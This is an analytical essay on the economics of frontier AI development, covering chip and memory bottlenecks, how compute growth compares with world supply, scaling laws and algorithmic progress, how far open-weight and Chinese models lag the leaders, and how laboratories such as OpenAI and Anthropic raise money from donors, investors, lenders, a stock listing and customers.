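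The bottleneck in AI chip production keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the processor to its memory, as the bottleneck in late 2024. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck in 2025. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Processors were easier to get, because AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers and AI companies could outbid phone makers for more. Getting more wafers this way will become harder as AI's share grows.

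The computing power of chips sold is still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The current rate fits the growth in buyers' spending, since the large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and price-performance usually improves by 49% a year, which together give 1.7 × 1.49, or 2.5. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but does not consider them statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can also jump. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Google's own chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

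A laboratory's compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply forever. If its compute grows fivefold each year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, its share of the supply doubles every year. A laboratory that starts with a tenth of the world's AI compute would have a fifth after one year and four fifths after three, and would need all of it after about 3.3 years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together 15% to 20%. Later in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* put OpenAI at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation.

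Both numbers in that fraction are uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The 16 million figure is based on the assumption that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If they take two quarters to start, only about 12 million were running, and the five laboratories had half of them.

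How long a laboratory's growth can continue depends as much on the growth rate of its total compute as on its starting share of the world's supply. The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs. OpenAI's total compute, which also covers experiments and users, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The table shows how many years after the end of 2025 a laboratory or group would need the entire supply, for different pairs of growth rates.

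| Share at the end of 2025 | Compute grows 5×, supply 2.5× | Compute grows 4×, supply 2.5× | Compute grows 4×, supply 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about OpenAI's) | 3.3 years | 4.9 years | 8.0 years |
| 18% (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 2.5 years | 3.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 38% (the five laboratories) | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |

The real limit comes earlier than these dates because other companies need chips too. Google and Meta, for example, use many of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend videos.

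The largest single runs have much more room to grow. Training Grok 4 over nine months would have taken about 64,000 H100s, less than half a percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. A laboratory can therefore keep enlarging its final runs for a while after growth in its total compute slows, by taking chips away from experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one to two years. Its earlier and more optimistic study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, projected enough chips by 2030 for a run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach 9 × 10^29 early in 2030. Such a run would occupy more than 100 million H100s for nine months, or about one in seven of all the AI chips in the world if supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. That may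 be physically possible, but a laboratory would have to be willing to commit that many chips to one model.

Supply could also speed up to meet demand, but once the leading laboratories use most of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers possible, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. A trillion dollars is already almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. Carey reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about any trend lasting more than a decade.

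### What a slowdown would do to the argument

Scarcity is already raising prices. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Over a longer period, though, a laboratory's compute would grow 2.5-fold a year if its share of the world's chips stayed constant. With the usual gains in price-performance, its spending would grow about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months. Training costs currently double every seven months.

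OpenAI's compute spending, $50 billion for 2026, would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029 if it kept tripling every year. It would reach about $250 billion if it grew 1.7-fold a year, and would stay at $50 billion with no growth. These figures don't account for whether customers and lenders would cover the spending, though Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

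Even the flat budget is over 360 times all the cash donations OpenAI received in its nonprofit years, so the premise that donations cannot supply such sums would still hold if growth slowed. A laboratory would also have to keep spending after it bought its chips. If chips lose about 28% of their value a year, the owner of a $100 billion fleet has to spend about $28 billion a year to keep its value constant, and a laboratory that rents chips covers that loss through its rent.

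If training compute grew more slowly, a laboratory could no longer cite exponential growth as the reason each funding round has to be several times larger than the last. It would still have a reason to want more money, because with a fixed supply of chips it could grow faster only by outbidding its rivals. But the amount it needed would then depend on how much its rivals were willing to pay, and an agreement among the laboratories to hold back, which some people in the industry have proposed, would reduce what they all pay.

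Investors who commit money in 2026 for the next five years have to estimate when growth will slow. If the compute used by the two leading laboratories keeps growing fourfold a year and the supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the two would need all the world's AI chips by the middle of 2029. Growth in the last two years of a five-year plan would then have to fall below the trend used to justify it.

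## What does a lab lose by spending less than the leaders?

According to premise 3, a lab that spends less than the leaders loses something essential. Several companies now spend at most a tenth of what the leaders spend, so outsiders can compare what they get for their money.

### Scaling laws

The main reason to expect spending to matter is that models improve by a predictable amount when their developers use more compute. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured this for language models. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its loss is a number for how far off its predictions are on average. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

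loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. A laboratory can use one to estimate from small runs how good a large run will be, and can show investors the estimate before it spends their money.

Returns diminish steeply, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. By the same formula, a laboratory that uses the leader's methods but spends a tenth as much has a loss only 12% higher. Small differences can still matter in long tasks. A model that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 98% right finishes it 13% of the time. But loss rises smoothly as spending falls, so there is no level of spending below which a laboratory suddenly can no longer compete.

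Better methods also improve the performance a lab can get from a given amount of compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but learned from more than four times as much text, and it performed better with about the same training compute.

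### Important work that took little compute

OpenAI wrote that massive compute "is certainly not a requirement to produce important results". The Transformer paper is the best-known item on its 2018 list of work done with modest amounts of compute. An H100 running at a third of its rated speed could train the paper's model in about six and a half hours. The same chip would need less than half an hour for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by having two networks compete. It would need about three minutes for Adam, a method for adjusting weights that became standard, and under two seconds for the variational autoencoder, another way of generating images.

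These examples are all successes chosen in hindsight, and they date from 2013 to 2017, when even the largest training runs were small. A discovery made with little compute can also take far more compute to exploit. Google researchers invented the Transformer on one machine with eight chips. Three years later, OpenAI used the design in GPT-3, which took about 40,000 times as much compute to train. So a lab without much money could have invented the Transformer, but it could not have trained GPT-3.

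### How fast old results get cheaper

In OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at classifying photographs. It fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law alone would have cut the cost about 11-fold over the same period.

Newer estimates for language models show faster progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Its paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes almost two years of that progress to the Transformer and another 8 to 16 months to Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares the Epoch AI estimate with Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year. It also cites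 an estimate of 3-fold a year for running models from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is based on the fall in the price of open-weight models, excluding the part due to cheaper chips. The weights of these models are public, so anyone can run them and competition keeps their prices near cost.

Current estimates of catch-up algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI. The highest is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of these studies, gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

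| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| *AI and Efficiency* | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | Predicting text | 2.8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models | 3-fold |
| Amodei | His guess for 2025 | 4-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | All training, including post-training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | The cheapest model to match an older score | 60-fold |

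The estimates differ partly because few models have both known compute and comparable test scores, and partly because they measure different things. MIRI's method finds the model that reached an old score with the least compute, regardless of who built it or how. The result is useful to a company trying to catch up, which can copy methods and train on the outputs of better models. A leader has no better model to learn from, so it should expect slower gains.

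Better algorithms probably explain only part of the improvement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so gains of 10-fold a year would make the newer model nearly a million times more efficient. The review's author finds that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar, and thinks much of the gain came from better training data. Developers now filter their text heavily and add text written by other models.

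### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million in the model's technical report. The figure assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip and covered 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and stock markets fell as investors wondered whether AI companies needed so many chips.

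The report said plainly that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Cottier and colleagues calculated that an A100 in a working cluster cost $31,000. At that price, the 2,048 H800s would cost more than $60 million, and the H800 is newer and more expensive than the A100. The $5.6 million should therefore be compared with the cost of other final runs, not with a rival's whole budget. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final run for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, cost $40 million.

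The saving was still large. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho guesses very roughly that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued in January 2025 that V3 was about what one would expect from the usual fall in costs. He said it came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older at a much lower cost, though the saving was far smaller than people were claiming.

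Later models have repeated the pattern. On Epoch AI's index of test results, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with about an eighth of the training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, with about 86 times less training compute. The second ratio makes Moonshot look better than it should, since Grok 4's compute is a speculative estimate and Ho thinks the model was inefficient for its size.

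### How many months behind

Most of the companies that work with much less compute than the leaders are Chinese, and they make most of the best open-weight models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Several groups have measured how far such companies trail the leaders, usually by finding how much earlier a leading model reached a similar score.

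The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9 sets of tasks, some of which it keeps private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for a model that was probably the best open-weight one when it came out in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open-weight models took to overtake the closed model that started each new phase of AI development.

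| Measured by | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
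| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own announcement, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and on those the model was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a public test, so private tests are better evidence. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best US model scored 83.4, but a gap in points doesn't show how long it takes to close.

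The lag also grows and shrinks in cycles. In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at one kind of coding. It also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in a general comparison while costing 40% less. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, placed it third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle since 2022, in which a leading laboratory finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They found that the time to catch up with the model that opened each phase had roughly halved from one phase to the next, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and about 5 for models that carry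 out long tasks on a computer. They still preferred Anthropic's model for their own work, even though Kimi K3 could outscore it on their tests.

Tom's Hardware's recent *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models' lag, previously three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. The US government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, though a recent change to the firm's tests lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

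A simple calculation gives lags of about this size. Suppose the compute in the leaders' runs grows fivefold a year and methods improve by a factor of a. The leaders' effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, then grows by a factor of 5a. A laboratory that uses the same methods with G times less compute trails by

lag in months = 12 × ln G ÷ ln(5a)

A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute trails them by about 10 months if methods improve 3-fold a year and by about 7 months if they improve 10-fold. With a hundredth, the lag doubles to 20 or 14 months. A large cut in spending causes a modest delay because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap. The measured lags are near or below the shorter estimates, which suggests that followers get help that the formula leaves out.

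By the same formula, a laboratory with a flat budget would see its largest run shrink to about a thirty-seventh the size of the leaders' in three years. It would then be 11 to 16 months behind and would lose another four or five months every year after that. A follower can spend less than the leaders, but its budget has to grow as fast as theirs for it to stay a constant distance behind.

### Why savings do not close the gap

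Leaders can use more efficient methods too. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a leader and a laboratory with a tenth of its compute can each get the result of a run twice as large, and the gap is still tenfold. Laboratories have mostly reinvested the compute they saved. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by about 80% in the year when better post-training allowed it to make GPT-5's final run smaller.

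Some methods help the laboratory with more compute more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023 could then come from two changes that help more at larger scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data, and would reflect growing budgets more than a steady supply of new ideas. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of 10^23.

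Ho considers which savings help followers more than leaders. He doubts that copying published or rumoured methods gives followers enough of an advantage, because leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their models. Copying is quick, though. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But a follower that learns a method on the day a rival releases a model still needs perhaps three months for its own training run, while the rival continues to make progress.

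The exception is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Only a laboratory that is behind can do this. In DeepSeek's tests of models distilled from R1, the method worked well for a larger model and poorly for a small one. R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, solved 80% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. A distilled model with 32 billion weights solved 73%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. Distilling R1 takes little material, around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

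Ho guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. That saving also depends on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best models. They can refuse customers, hide their models' reasoning or keep those models to themselves, and Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation in October 2026.

### The compute it takes to find better methods

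A lab with less money could try to compensate with better ideas, but researchers need compute to test them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3 and added up the compute reported in the original papers. The experiments in the Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, roughly five times OpenAI's figure for the compute used to train the model.

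Half of the innovations could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer, which cost between $100,000 and $210,000 to rent for a year at the prices Denain and Wu assume. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them can take many chips at once. For the rest, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and the computation will cost $1.3 million to $2.5 million at the same prices.

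Those sums are tiny beside a leading laboratory's budget, but they understate the cost of research. Barnett counted only published successes, which leaves out failed attempts, the later work of checking that a method still helps in a much larger model, and everything the closed laboratories invented and kept secret. The sums also exclude post-training, which takes a growing share of compute. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

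*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how readily labs can replace one with the other. A value of zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and a value well above one means that more of one can easily make up for less of the other. When the calculation uses all research compute, the estimate is 2.58, so a lab short of chips could compensate by hiring more researchers. When it uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would not help.

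The disagreement is over whether small experiments show what will work in a large model. If they do, a lab with a modest budget can compete on ideas, but if they often mislead, each test gets more expensive as the leading models grow. The leading labs seem to believe in testing at scale, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. This is weak evidence that such testing is necessary, because a company with plenty of chips has little reason to economise.

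Chips also attract researchers. Qian reports that Chinese companies struggle to hire from American labs, partly because they give researchers less freedom to try out ideas and partly because they pay roughly an eighth as much. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

### Sutskever's return to research

In 2017, Ilya Sutskever credited nearly all progress to running big experiments quickly, but he has since moved away from that view. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built its only product, a safe AI far more capable than people.

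In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said AI was returning to an age of research, like the one from 2012 to 2020, but with big computers. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and said scaling had attracted companies because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models. But he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He saw their main weakness as generalising far worse than people do, and he did not expect size alone to fix that.

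He also argued that research needs some compute, but not more than anyone else has. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and the Transformer experiments used at most a few dozen. His company had raised $3 billion, and he thought its research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because they spend much of their money on serving customers, on sales and on product features.

The figures only partly support his claim. If the company spent all $3 billion on compute over three years, that would be $1 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on research compute in 2025, not counting the compute used to serve customers. Some of that went into improving products, but the rest was probably still several times $1 billion, and OpenAI's budget has grown a great deal since.

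Safe Superintelligence is a direct test of whether a lab can give up its place on every leaderboard and still reach the frontier later with a better idea. It had released no model by the time of the interview, so outsiders had nothing to measure. Even if it succeeded, part of the argument for raising large amounts of capital would still hold. In Sutskever's view a lab needs less money, but his company still raised more than twenty times as much from investors as OpenAI received in cash donations. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product.

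### Leading, following and studying

A lab that wants to have the best model at any given time has to spend what the leaders spend, or find an idea big enough to make up the difference. That spending has risen quickly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in 2023 at $433 million, about what the company spent in four days of the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. Premise 3 is close to true for a lab with this aim, but not strictly true, because the best model has often not been the one with the most compute.

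A lab can stay about six months behind the leaders for far less money than it takes to lead. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in 2025 and released a model six months behind the frontier in June 2026, though it probably spent more in 2026. Its 2025 spending alone was still more than all the cash OpenAI raised from donors, and its spending has to grow with the leaders' budgets. At 3.4-fold a year, it would reach $2.5 billion in 2027. By July 2026, Z.ai was planning a second stock market listing, in Shanghai, to raise more money.

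Labs that spend less than the leaders also earn less, so they depend on outside money for a larger share of their spending. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than half of what it spent on research compute. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's AI industry to stay unprofitable until perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing on price.

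Much research doesn't need a frontier model, including much of the work on new training methods, on why models fail and on how to test them. A thousand H100s, the amount Barnett expects a typical innovation to need in 2028, would cost $13 million to $26 million to rent for a year. The $137 million that OpenAI received in cash donations would pay for five to ten such years, before salaries. Labs that trail the leaders make this work cheaper, because a research group can download a model a few months behind the best and study its weights directly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Donations and grants can be enough for such research, but some safety researchers argue that their work requires the newest models, so they would need to match the leaders' spending or persuade a leader to give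 them access.

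## Who can supply the money?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more on compute every two days than OpenAI received in cash donations in all its years as a nonprofit. Several kinds of funder could pay that much, and they want very different things in return. The amounts each has provided so far are the best evidence on whether gifts are too small and whether investors can supply enough.

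### Donors and governments

Donors get no financial return. The largest gifts now in prospect would come from the founders of AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders each hold more than 200 million shares, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. At the price of Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, the pledged shares would be worth more than $90 billion. That would pay for less than a year of the computing Anthropic has on order, which Tom's Hardware estimates will cost about $103 billion a year. The founders have this money to give only because investors value the company so highly.

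Governments mostly offer researchers free computing time, which research groups apply for. In January 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later. The proposed budget of about $430 million a year was roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million public machine that opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, which many research groups share. Meta used about three times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, about half as many as xAI's Colossus already had.

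Machines of this size suit research that does not need a frontier model. They are poor evidence of what a government could afford, since Carey's 2018 ceiling for the US government was 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. The premise that grants cannot supply the money therefore reflects what governments have chosen to fund. Some state money reaches frontier laboratories as investment rather than grants. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

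### Private investors

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a few months after OpenAI opened to investors, and had committed a total of $13 billion by 2025. In return it got a stake worth about $135 billion by November 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic ajunge să valoreze 350 miliarde dolari*. It also got a very large customer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates, from accounts made public through Ed Zitron, that close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft. That is more than Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over six years, though Microsoft had to buy and run the chips behind the services it sold.

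In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Nairametrics had reported a month earlier that Amazon had committed $50 billion and that Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank had committed $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Adding $122 billion to that valuation gives $852 billion, so these commitments probably made up most of the March round. If so, about two-thirds of the round came from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing. The largest single sum OpenAI had raised doubled about once a year from Microsoft's first investment to this round.

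The next round was much harder. OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes investors' weaker interest to worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. Participants such as Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price have no computing to sell OpenAI, so they make money only if they can later sell their shares for more than they paid. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until at least 2027.

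Anthropic's valuation rose even faster, from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, when the company raised $65 billion. It had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June.

### Lenders

Lenders want interest and some assurance of repayment, which a young company with large obligations cannot easily give. Anthropic's ordinary bank credit is therefore fairly small. It has a five-year credit line of $15 billion, up from about $3 billion before September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

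Lenders have provided far more, $98 billion in two deals, to buy chips that Anthropic will rent. In the larger deal, worth $63 billion, banks and the investment firm Blackstone lend to a company set up to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips (TPUs). The company leases the chips and equipment to Anthropic, and the rent repays the loans.

If Anthropic stops paying, the company that owns the equipment can sell it. If the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom has agreed to pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's total liability could reach about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). An analyst at the ratings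 agency KBRA warned that TPUs would be harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them.

These loans are only partly evidence that lenders trust Anthropic. Broadcom's promise covers the senior lenders, who get paid first and supplied about $43.5 billion of the $63 billion, according to CNA's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. These lenders are relying mostly on Broadcom. The ratings agency Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time.

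Suppliers also lend directly. Anthropic can borrow up to $77 billion from Broadcom, Google and Amazon through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. Broadcom's part is $42 billion. The interest rate on Broadcom's notes is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of their market price. The loan would therefore become more expensive when Anthropic was less able to pay. It is already more expensive than the bank credit line, which has an interest rate 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, at least for a company with a good credit rating.

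### The stock market

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Before fees, Anthropic received about $118 billion, more than four-fifths of all it had raised up to June. The previous record for an initial public offering was SpaceX's $86.2 billion in June, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

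Public shareholders get a claim on the company's future profits and little say in how it is run. The suppliers' shares carry no votes. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares each and AMD bought $2.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. The other suppliers that invested were Broadcom, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC. Google's purchase counted towards an investment it had already agreed to make.

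The sale is strong evidence that investors can supply the sums a frontier laboratory needs, but the valuation changed a great deal beforehand. The figure under discussion was $2 trillion in August and $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion in early November. The final valuation was about $1.5 trillion, in the same month that OpenAI struggled to raise a sixth as much. A laboratory's ability to raise money from investors therefore depends on their mood in the month when it needs the money.

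### Customers

The 2019 version of the argument left out customers, because OpenAI had hardly any. Customers have since become the fastest-growing source of money. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Customers get a service for their money but no share of the company.

Anthropic's revenue for every dollar it spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit, $974 million. It returned to a loss in the third quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The first-quarter figures below and the third quarter's revenue per dollar of compute are calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

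| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | about $1.70 | −$567 million |

The third-quarter loss includes a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations by employees and others. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The fall in revenue per dollar of compute is more worrying, since it came from the expensive short-term capacity that Anthropic rented to meet demand.

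Newspapers also reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $94.3 billion was an accounting charge on notes that holders could convert into shares. The notes became worth more as the company's value rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though the company pays nobody. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

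OpenAI had a much larger operating loss than Anthropic in 2025, at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, but Anthropic lost slightly more in proportion to revenue. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gives Anthropic's operating loss as $8.06 billion, or $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, against OpenAI's $1.60. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first profit while OpenAI's losses were still growing.

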